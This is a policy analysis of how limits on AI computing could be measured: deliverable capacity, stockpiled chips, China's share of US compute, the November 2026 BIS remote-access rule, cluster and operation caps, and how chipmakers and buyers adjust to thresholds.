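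This is a serious defect because, while electricity is short, the cap barely restricts C, which couldn't run many more chips anyway. When the shortage ends, the regulator has to impose the whole restriction at once, on a firm that has already paid for the chips. Owners also won't leave the chips in storage for lack of customers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company could not meet all the demand for its computing in 2026 and that this might continue into 2027, Báo Mới reported.

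Stored chips also become more useful in one respect. Egan cites research finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 35,000 of the same chips a year from now. So although C's stockpile falls behind the newest hardware, it comes closer to what is needed to reproduce today's most capable models.

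Cost is the main restraint on stockpiling chips. Over an assumed life of five years, $5 billion of racks lose about $83 million in value each month, and they earn nothing while in a warehouse. Wccftech reported that Nadella was wary of buying too many chips of one generation. Improving energy efficiency is another reason not to stockpile. Pilz and colleagues found that the computation leading AI supercomputers perform per watt increases by a factor of 1.34 each year, so after two years new chips do about 80 per cent more work with the same electricity. A firm that has waited years for a grid connection would rather use it for new chips than for old ones from its warehouse.

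But that reasoning assumes the firm can buy new chips. A Chinese laboratory under export controls may have no better use for the power, and its government may not mind the expense. So the stockpile objection is fairly weak when applied to commercial firms that can buy chips freely, but very strong when applied to the holders that export controls are meant to restrict.

The simplest fix is to lengthen the period. A 12-month period would count C's new connection a year before it opened. Because data centres take 12 to 18 months to build, most of the sites that could power chips within a year are already visibly under construction. But the limits from power, cooling and networking matter less as the period gets longer. A five-year period would deal with stockpiles only by making deliverable capacity hardly different from the chip count it was supposed to replace.

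A holder can also increase its capacity without any new power. C's 70,000 running H100s draw 105 MW. If C had B300s in storage and swapped them in, the same power would run about 52,500 of them at 2 kW each, which would match about 119,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. C would exceed a cap of 80,000 H100-equivalents within weeks. The rule should therefore count the best fleet a holder could run with its power, regardless of which chips are plugged in.

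A separate cap on stored chips is more direct. If each firm could store no more than 20,000, C would have to sell 210,000 of its chips, and other firms could use them. The level is hard to set because every growing firm has some chips in transit. A firm that installs 5,000 chips a month and waits three months for each delivery needs room for 15,000. At the assumed price, the $3 billion of racks a month mentioned in Amazon's emails comes to 54,000 chips, so the same delay would put about 162,000 chips in storage. A storage limit equal to four months of recent installations would be high enough for both firms. It would also force a firm whose power was late to stop taking deliveries. Inspectors would have to count chips in warehouses as well as in data centres, but this seems the best of the fixes.

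Drafters could also count the electricity that a holder has contracted for. Cleanview found more than 40 GW of power deals between Amazon and its partners, when the company's US data centres had a capacity of less than 15 GW. A cap that counted every deal would treat Amazon as almost three times its present size. Some of these deals don't correspond to chips. They include 17.9 GW of solar power, which produces nothing at night, and Amazon has long bought renewable electricity to match its consumption on paper while its data centres drew from the local grid. The total also covers Amazon's whole cloud business, not only AI. Contracted power would be a poor measure for a cap but a good one for deciding when a firm must report, because filings and permits show a firm's plans years before the chips start running.

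### China at 10 per cent of the United States

The proposal to hold China's AI computing to a tenth of the American level is a share cap, so its effect depends on which totals it compares. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), argued for it in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 25 August 2025 (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

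The letter combines two limits. One is a "rolling technical threshold", which would stop American companies from selling China chips more than marginally better than the best it can make at commercial scale. The other is the 10 per cent ceiling, under which BIS could approve or refuse licences according to how much the chips would add to China's total. Moolenaar wanted the second limit because a rule about individual chips doesn't prevent "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips".

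The House Select Committee on the CCP's letter defines China's total as its own chip production plus the chips sold to it. This definition counts stored chips in full and leaves out rented ones. The letter doesn't define the American total or specify whether the comparison covers one year's chips or all chips accumulated so far.

Whether the totals cover one year or all chips accumulated so far determines whether China could buy any. The letter puts US deployments in 2025 at around 14 million chips and cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. If both totals cover a single year, China may add 1.4 million chips, and BIS could license 1.2 million of them. But Harithas's paper for CSIS puts the total number of chips the United States would have by the end of 2025 at 14.3 million, against 4.6 million for China. If the totals cover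 all accumulated chips, China's ceiling is 1.43 million, it already has more than three times that, and BIS could license none. The letter's 14 million is so close to Harithas's figure that it may be the accumulated total, misread as one year's deployments.

Published comparisons of the two countries range just as widely.

| What the comparison covers | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|
| All AI chips at the end of 2025, projected by CSIS | 32% |
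| Performance of known AI supercomputers in early 2025, from Pilz and colleagues | 20% |
| China's target for its national computing network, against the H100s of five US laboratories, from CSIS | 3% |

The 3 per cent figure compares a government target with part of the American fleet, and Harithas suspects the target may be deliberate misdirection. Pilz and colleagues measure performance, which is closer to the purpose, but estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. The 32 per cent figure counts weak and strong chips equally. It also includes 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for 2025. If Huawei made 400,000 over the two years, China's total would fall to about 3.1 million chips and its share to 22 per cent.

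The best comparison for this purpose is probably between all the chips China holds and those the United States can run within 12 months. This has the same form as the CFTC's limit. American officials can't check which Chinese chips have power, so it is prudent to assume that all of them could. Chips in American warehouses give the United States no present advantage. If 15 per cent of the 14.3 million US chips were waiting for power, the American total would fall to 12.2 million, and China's holdings would rise from 32 to 38 per cent of that total. Under the 50 per cent shipment condition, by contrast, those idle chips raise the amount companies can sell to China.

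Under this version, a delay to power lines in Virginia would lower the number of chips that Nvidia could sell in China, and neither Nvidia nor its customers could predict the ceiling far in advance. BIS could reduce the problem by fixing the American total once a year.

Even a well-measured cap of 10 per cent would not prevent a very large training run. A ceiling of 1.43 million chips is about three to five times the 300,000 to 500,000 that Harithas expected leading American clusters to reach. China could put a third of its allowance in one laboratory and match those clusters in number of chips, though not in quality. If the American total tripled in a year, the ceiling would rise to about 4.3 million, almost as many chips as Harithas thought China had. The proposal would restrict how widely China can run AI, but a government worried about China's best single model would also need a limit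 per laboratory.

### Where the comparison with commodities fails

A trader's power over sellers ends when the futures contracts expire, whereas chips last for years. The CFTC can tie its tightest limits to a contract's delivery date, but chips have no such date, so a regulator has to choose the period. As Firm A's case shows, that choice can determine who is in breach.

Unlike wheat, computing time can't be stored, though chips can. If Firm A's 33,300 idle chips wait a year for power, about 292 million chip-hours are lost, but the chips can still be used for most of their working lives. Next month's deliverable capacity can therefore be an excellent measure of the computing on offer that month but a poor measure of what a holder could do in two years. For wheat, a single estimate of the stock comes much closer to measuring both immediate and later supply.

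Chips also vary more in quality than wheat of a standard grade. A regulator would need to estimate deliverable capacity separately for each kind of work, or accept a total in H100-equivalents that hides the differences.

The most important difference between the limits is their purpose. A squeeze depends on a trader's share of the supply, whereas the danger from a training run depends on its absolute size. Ten firms with 10 per cent of the world's computing each can't corner the market, but each might be able to train a dangerous model. A safety cap therefore can't be derived from the CFTC's 25 per cent figure and has to be based on evidence about what models of a given size can do.

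The CFTC exempts a grain merchant's hedges from position limits because the merchant doesn't threaten the market. But a cloud company with real customers is just as able to train a dangerous model as a speculator with none, so commercial need doesn't justify exempting it from a safety cap. If the company actually rents out its chips, commercial need is a good reason to exempt it from a cap meant to prevent hoarding.

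## Counting access and use instead of ownership

Deliverable capacity includes rented chips, so a regulator who measures it has to decide which company each rented chip counts towards. The owner has legal title. Whoever controls the chip decides who may run work on it and can cut them off. A customer has access if it can run work on the chip, but uses the chip only while that work is running.

In a hypothetical example, leasing company L buys 1,000 H100s and leases them to cloud company M, which runs them in its data centre in Norway. Developer D, the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company, reserves 800 of them day and night for a year. D's jobs use 500 of them on average. If D stops paying, M can cut off its access.

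| What the regulator counts | Company | H100s | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | L | 1,000 | 15.8 million |
| Chips controlled | M | 1,000 | 15.8 million |
| Chips the customer can use | D | 800 | 12.7 million |
| Chips in use, on average | D | 500 | 7.9 million |

A cap of 600 chips per company would bind L if it counted ownership, M if it counted control, D if it counted access, and no company if it counted use.

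BIS has tried more than one of these. Its January 2025 limits on where large cloud companies could place their computing power counted chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to CustomsMobile. This assigns all 1,000 chips to L, although M runs them. BIS already knew that the roles could be separate. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS reorganised its approval scheme for data centres partly because different companies may own the building, own the chips and have access to the computing.

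An operator can also have less control than in M's case, providing only space and power for a tenant's servers. Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, warned that such operators could still be liable under US export rules, and advised them to find out who owns the chips in their buildings, who has access to them and for what purpose.

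### The November 2026 rule

For years, US export controls covered hardware but not remote access to it. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not lawfully buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

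ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, but even if the true amount were half that, leaving it out would seriously undercount China's computing power.

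BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, certain companies with access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS decides applications case by case, so the figure is a threshold for needing a licence, not a cap.

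| Chip | TPP per chip | Fewest chips above 12 million TPP | Same 8-bit speed in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | about 760 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | about 510 |

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates the same chip counts. It notes that BIS guidance from May 2025 directed suppliers' attention to data centres above 10 MW. At 1.5 kW each, 758 H100s need about 1.1 MW.

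A cluster of 758 H100s is very small for frontier training. At 40 per cent of full speed, it would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The low threshold makes more sense if the aim is to limit China's total computing, because it also covers data centres that run models for Chinese companies but don't train them.

The rule still applies after delivery. A data centre in Norway that starts renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change of use, even though no chip has moved. This is a large extension of export control, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it. BIS earlier supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill.

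### Whose access counts

Under the rule's ultimate-parent test, D counts as a Chinese company wherever its office is. Suppliers must also obtain information about who directly or indirectly owns or controls a data centre's customers, to prevent companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

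According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also counts access through intermediaries, including customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A supplier may therefore need to know about its customer's customers, and sometimes about those customers' own customers.

BIS counts the access a customer has at each data centre or group of linked data centres, rather than the customer's total access. Data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads over a network as one system. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites has access to 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold, although each site provides only 6.3 million. If it instead rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, it has access to 111 million TPP, but no single data centre exceeds the threshold.

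It is less clear whether to add customers' computing power together. If one data centre rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies, they have 15.8 million TPP in total, or about 3.2 million each. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a threshold for access by "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale uses the plural, "companies". BIS uses both in its explanation. Adding the customers together suits a limit on China's total computing, while counting them separately suits a limit on the largest training run.

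Data centres in the United States are outside the rule, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without adding to the count. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

BIS also applies a different test under a 2023 control. It now says that this control already required a licence for chips sent to a data centre where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of total compute. A Chinese company that rents 550 of a site's 1,000 H100s exceeds the older limit but not the new one, while one that rents 5,000 of 100,000 exceeds only the new limit. The older test helps determine whether a data centre exists mainly to serve one company, but it doesn't measure how much computing that company gets.

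### Shared and part-time access

TPP measures speed, so a threshold in TPP needs a way to account for time. BIS has not settled how it will count a chip that a customer shares or rents for only part of the day. WilmerHale notes that BIS also did not define "remote access". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for public comment, which closes on 19 January 2027.

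The choice can put the same arrangement well over the threshold or well under it.

| What a Chinese customer has | Counting every chip it can reach | Counting its average share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 H100s for eight hours a night | 25.3 million TPP (over) | 8.4 million (under) |
| 5 per cent of the running time on a shared pool of 2,000 H100s | 31.7 million (over) | 1.6 million (under) |
| 2 per cent of requests to a model running on 5,000 H100s | 79.2 million (over) | 1.6 million (under) |

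Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the trigger as "accessible computing power" above 12 million, which suggests counting every chip that can be accessed. That reading would be simple to apply to D, whose contract reserves 800 chips. It would be harsh for a foreign AI company with a handful of Chinese customers, since their few requests could make all of its chips count.

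An average has the opposite weakness. It counts 1,600 chips used for eight hours a night as 533 chips running all day, which is right for total computing but hides the larger cluster the customer can use at night. BIS could set one limit on chip-hours per month and another on the number of chips available at once. Renting 758 H100s for an average month amounts to about 553,000 chip-hours.

### Recommender systems and the 90-day period

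BIS exempts computing that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, such as the videos in an app's feed. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

This part of the rule depends on use, not access. A Chinese company's 10,000 rented H100s are exempt while they run a video feed, but they count as 158 million TPP if the company trains a language model on them overnight.

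The exemption could be large. According to ChinaTalk, DayOne, which runs the two largest sites linked to Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Public figures don't show how much of that computing runs recommendations. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A generous reading of the exemption could therefore remove much of the rule's effect.

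Data centres that were already providing computing above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise, they may "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from getting new chips. Katten found that BIS's rule exempts recommender systems, but the preamble says that existing operators serving them need a licence after 90 days. Operators need BIS to correct this conflict before the deadline.

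### Counting the chips in a cluster

A regulator can also count the chips in a cluster, regardless of who owns or rents them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt development of AI that is much smarter than people. The treaty would prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

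Counting chips by cluster instead of by owner changes who is over the limit. If the limit is 16 H100s per cluster, a company with ten in each of 100 unconnected offices is under it, even though it owns 1,000 chips. Twenty people who each put one H100 into a shared machine room are over it. They could train a model together, while the company could not easily train a large model on its scattered chips.

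The cluster limit supports the draft's limits on training. Governments would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring is practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Inspectors therefore only need to check large clusters.

At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster is a poor way to do a prohibited run. But they would reach the approval threshold of 10²² in 18 days. The cluster limit therefore can't enforce the approval requirement, and lowering it would hardly help, because even a single H100 would reach 10²² in about ten months.

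If the draft counted only processing speed, a party could run larger models under the same limit by choosing H200s, which have more memory. A matching limit on memory would prevent this.

The BIS threshold is about 47 times higher than MIRI's, mostly because the two have different purposes. BIS wants to limit the computing available to particular foreign companies, and can ignore small amounts. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent dangerous training by anyone, including companies that nobody has yet identified as a risk.

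### Hardware caps and operation caps

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, contrasts caps on hardware with caps on operations. His example of an operation cap is 10²¹ operations a month. With chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, a researcher could use that allowance to run one H100 for 29 days or 700 H100s for an hour. His hardware cap of five H100s would rule out the 700-chip run but allow about five times as many operations in a month.

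The two caps would also have to be administered differently. A central cloud provider could enforce an operation cap by allocating computing time, or chips could count their own operations. A hardware cap needs a register of chips and a way to confirm their location.

In a July 2025 study, Barnett tested how each kind of cap might affect research into better algorithms, which make a fixed cap less restrictive over time. He catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. They came from two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and from the earlier models these were based on.

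For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and the combined speed of the hardware. For example, the experiments behind the Transformer, the design used in most language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight older Nvidia chips. He then checked which innovations would have fitted under caps of different sizes.

A cap at the speed of eight H100s would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically.

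The two caps would exclude different work. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. One of these, ZeRO, a method for training across many chips, used hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second, or about 50 H100s, so a cap of eight H100s would have excluded it even though an operation cap would have allowed it. A hardware cap is therefore better at slowing research into large-scale training, while an operation cap does more to restrict work that requires training many models.

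The figure of about half is rough and could be too high or too low. Published papers rarely include all the failed experiments, so the real work probably used more computing than Barnett could count. The study also leaves out secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI and most later tests at larger scale. But researchers working under a cap would waste less computing. The count gives each innovation equal weight, so excluding half of them might lose much more or much less than half of the progress.

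More importantly, the result describes past research. Among innovations that used more than negligible computing, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year, while hardware capacity roughly doubled. Barnett expects the median innovation in 2028 to use about 1,000 H100s if this growth continues. A cap of eight H100s would then exclude far more than half of new work, at least until researchers adapted. In addition to limiting chips, the MIRI draft would restrict research into more efficient algorithms.

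### Why training thresholds don't measure holdings

A training-compute threshold, such as the EU's at 10²⁵ operations, counts the operations used to train one model. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reported that BIS set another in January 2025, requiring a licence to export the weights (parameters) of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A closed model is one whose developer does not publish its weights. BIS removed this control when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

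The table shows how long H100 fleets of different sizes would need to reach these levels at 40 per cent of full speed.

| H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 495 years |
| 758 | 38 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A model trained with 10²⁶ operations could have come from 10,000 chips in about ten months or from 100,000 in one month. The developer may have rented all the chips and own none when a regulator sees the model. A cloud company with 100,000 chips never reaches a training threshold if it only runs other people's models.

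A developer can also stay under a per-model threshold of 10²⁵ operations while using far more in total. For example, training 100 separate models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold is acceptable if the danger comes from the single most capable model, but it makes no sense in a rule meant to limit a company's total computing.

### The case for counting use, and its costs

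Use is the closest of these measures to what many rules try to limit. Unlike a count of running chips, a measure of use can distinguish a video feed from a weapons laboratory's training run, even when both run on identical hardware. Scher and colleagues favour finer control because it would allow more safe work to continue with fewer inspections.

The privacy objection is strongest where a rule distinguishes between kinds of work. An operator can often count a customer's chip-hours without looking at the customer's data. But to tell whether the customer is ranking videos or training a language model, the operator or an inspector needs to know something about the program, which may be a trade secret. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their treaty could leak sensitive information.

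Operators also object to the work involved. In 2024, the Commerce Department was considering a rule that would make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) said the proposal gave too little guidance on what providers had to do and ignored "market realities" about who can see customer information. Its members had an interest in avoiding the cost, but the second complaint is fair, because the company that owns a chip may never learn who is using it when access is sold through a chain of resellers.

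The November 2026 rule spreads that work widely. BIS expects about 100 extra licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, but that figure understates the burden because suppliers must check data centres' customers even when no licence is needed. The threshold makes this worse for small operators. Buying 758 H100s is enough to bring a data centre's customer list under scrutiny, and at MIRI's price they cost about $24 million, a modest purchase for a data centre.

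Use can also be counted only after it happens, when the customer may already have trained a model and copied its weights. Access is easier to control beforehand, because a contract for 800 chips exists before the first job runs. BIS relies on this when it requires a licence for access that a data centre "will provide". A regulator could therefore set its main limit on access and consult records of actual work when deciding on exemptions.

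An operator can also enforce a cap on operations during a job, by metering the work and stopping it at the limit. But each operator sees only its own part of the job. If a developer divides a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations equally among five cloud companies, each records 3 × 10²⁴ and has no reason to stop the work at a limit of 10²⁵. To catch the run in time, the companies would have to report running totals to a shared register, which would hold a detailed record of every large AI developer's activity.

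## How buyers and sellers respond to the measure

A developer may respond to what a rule counts by dividing one training run among five cloud companies, so that none of them records the whole. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. A measure is informative because it usually changes along with something people care about. Once a limit applies to the measure, people have a reason to change it without changing what it tracks, which makes it a poorer guide.

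The January 2026 rule on H200s gives manufacturers a reason to inflate their American sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited exports to China and Macau to half of what US customers have received. American shipments used to be a fair sign of American demand, but now a manufacturer can sell one more H200 to China for every two extra it sells in the United States. If the limit is holding back sales to China and each of those sales earns $10,000 in profit, the manufacturer could lose up to $5,000 on each extra American sale without being worse off. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

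The harm from a response to the measure depends on what a party gives up to lower its count. A firm that switches off 20,000 chips has done what the regulator wanted, but it would give up nothing if it got the same reduction by changing the name on an invoice.

### Lawful adjustment and violation

Many responses are legal. A manufacturer may design a chip to meet a published limit, a buyer may order before a rule takes effect, and a company may rent chips it can't buy. Smuggling and lying about who owns a customer are violations. Lawful adjustment usually means that the rule counts the wrong thing, which a regulator can fix by rewriting the rule. Violations call for enforcement, and a better measure may not reduce them.

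An adjustment that looks lawful at the time may later turn out to have been a violation. Companies that rented chips to Chinese customers in 2025 could point to years of BIS guidance that remote access was outside the controls. In November 2026, BIS said its 2023 rule had already covered some of these arrangements. National Law Review calls this reading retroactive and expects it to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, while Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

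### Chips designed to fit under a threshold

The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if its performance rating was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips ran at 600 GB per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a rating of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

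A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as those it controlled. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Ordinary demand doesn't explain these designs well, since no customer would ask for slower links, and Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test.

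After BIS dropped the link criterion in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under a threshold of 2,400, and its performance density of about 2.9 is under a threshold of 3.2. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, so the new rule was much better than the old one at restricting training. But BIS didn't count memory bandwidth, and the H20's memory runs at 4 TB per second, faster than the H100's. With the 70 GB model used earlier and one user per chip, the H20 could produce up to 57 tokens a second, about a fifth more than the H100.

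In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth. The January 2026 rule included a threshold for memory bandwidth.

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, estimated that manufacturers had legally shipped over a million chips designed for China that were just under the limits, including the H20 and AMD's MI308X. The thresholds mainly affected which chips Chinese companies bought. They don't account for all of those sales, because demand for running models was growing everywhere and the companies would have bought some kind of chip anyway.

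One remedy is to add a tier with lighter restrictions just below the threshold. In 2023, BIS added such a tier for weaker chips, which exporters could send to China after notifying the agency and waiting 25 days for a review. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described these as chips with performance just below the restricted threshold. But the new tier has its own lower threshold, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below it.

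A cap on a holder's total has no such edge, since a chip rated at 2,368 TPP adds 2,368 to the total. But it still favours chips that are strong in whatever the total omits. If a cap of 790 million TPP covered every chip, a holder could own either 49,900 H100s or about 333,600 H20s. Together, the H20s would have nearly eight times the memory bandwidth of the H100s. A second cap on total bandwidth would close that gap.

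Manufacturers can also change a chip's rating without changing the hardware. Patel and colleagues say that in practice an H100 falls more than 25 per cent short of its advertised speed, even on repeated matrix multiplication. High ratings help manufacturers sell chips, but a cap in TPP gives them a reason to publish lower ones. If Nvidia cut the H100's rating by 25 per cent and BIS accepted the new figure, an allocation of 790 million TPP would cover about 66,500 chips instead of 49,900. BIS could prevent this by fixing each chip's rating when the chip first goes on sale.

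### Buying ahead of a cap

A buyer who expects a limit next year has a reason to buy this year. The incentive is strongest under a cap on annual purchases, which doesn't count chips the buyer already owns. Under a cap on total holdings, early purchases still count, unless the drafters exempt chips bought before the cap takes effect.

Some companies asked BIS for more time to prepare for the 2022 controls. BIS agreed that a longer delay would reduce confusion, but said that six months' notice would also have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. This prediction is plausible, but BIS made it while defending its own timetable.

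There is some direct evidence of early buying. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for A800s due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. BIS restricted the A800 that October. But the companies were also competing to build chatbots after ChatGPT's success, and American companies that faced no such controls were placing very large orders too.

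A comparison with unrestricted buyers can help separate the two causes. Suppose buyers who expect a cap increase their purchases from 20,000 chips to 60,000 in the quarter before it starts, while unrestricted buyers go from 100,000 to 150,000. Growing at the same rate as the unrestricted buyers would have taken the first group to 30,000, so the other 30,000 chips may be early purchases. This estimate assumes that both groups' demand would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is doubtful for China and the United States.

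The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left a long gap before companies had to comply. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the compliance dates as 15 May 2025 for most provisions and 15 January 2026 for the rest. Patel and colleagues explain that BIS tried to remove the advantage of buying in the gap by counting shipments from 13 January 2025. It was unclear how BIS would learn of those shipments, since nobody had to report them yet. Backdating also meant that a company waiting for approval as a trusted buyer could keep ordering chips, then be refused and find itself far over the ordinary allowance.

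BIS announced in May 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule, but didn't do so until November 2026. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Some buyers were probably hurrying to finish before the new rule, but nobody has shown how many. The safest approach is to announce a limit and start counting on the same day, and to give companies extra time only for the paperwork.

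### Dividing purchases

If a limit applies to each buyer separately, related buyers can each have their own allowance. The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed every customer about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Huawei had already used a complicated web of shell companies to obtain chips and chipmaking tools, and Patel and colleagues thought the US government would be unable to prevent the same thing with AI chips.

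BIS never enforced the rule, so no one can check this prediction. A rise in small orders wouldn't have proved evasion anyway, because unconnected universities and hospitals also place them. Better evidence would be a cluster of orders just below 1,700 from young companies with the same owner, lender or data centre.

The evidence is stronger for controls on China. In 2023, BIS cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. Some of those subsidiaries may have existed for ordinary business reasons, since large Chinese cloud companies serve customers abroad. BIS responded by looking at where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

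The obvious remedy is to count related buyers together, as the CFTC does with commonly controlled trading accounts, but ownership tests also have thresholds that buyers can stay below. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to affiliates in which they owned at least 50 per cent. A blacklisted company with a 49 per cent stake would fall below that threshold but could still have a great deal of influence. BIS then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A test of who makes the decisions is harder to avoid than a percentage, but harder for an honest seller to apply.

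Operators can divide their services as well as their purchases. The November 2026 rule adds up a customer's computing across linked data centres. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese and other restricted customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice. The separation may make it easier to see who is using what, but it may also lower the amount counted under the rule without reducing anyone's total computing.

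### Renting in place of buying

The World Bank describes computing as highly tradable across borders. A developer in Shenzhen can send a training job to Malaysia over a cable and get the finished model back the same way. A cap on buying chips therefore gives the developer a reason to rent them.

Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips there. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that overseas rental would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing by the end of the year, with three-quarters of that rental in Southeast Asia. The institute expected overseas rental's share of China's computing to reach 31 per cent by the end of 2027.

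Data centres in the region have grown at the same time. In early 2025, Patel and colleagues were tracking about 3 GW of capacity under construction in Malaysia, roughly Meta's worldwide total at the start of 2024. They argued that only AI could explain so much capacity in one place. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

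It is much harder to say how much of this building the controls caused. There are several other explanations:

- Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, which pushed projects across the border to Johor, in southern Malaysia. Johor also has cheap electricity and good access to undersea cables.
- CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, attributes growth in the region's computing centres mainly to expansion and to laws that require companies to keep data locally.
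- American demand matters too. Weijers, Veld and Baker found that US companies operate 48 per cent of data-centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment. Patel and colleagues add that power shortages at home make foreign sites more attractive.
- Beijing has its own restrictions. Lee, in *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs*, reports that it ordered domestic companies to stop using foreign hardware to develop models, which would push training abroad even if Washington allowed every sale.

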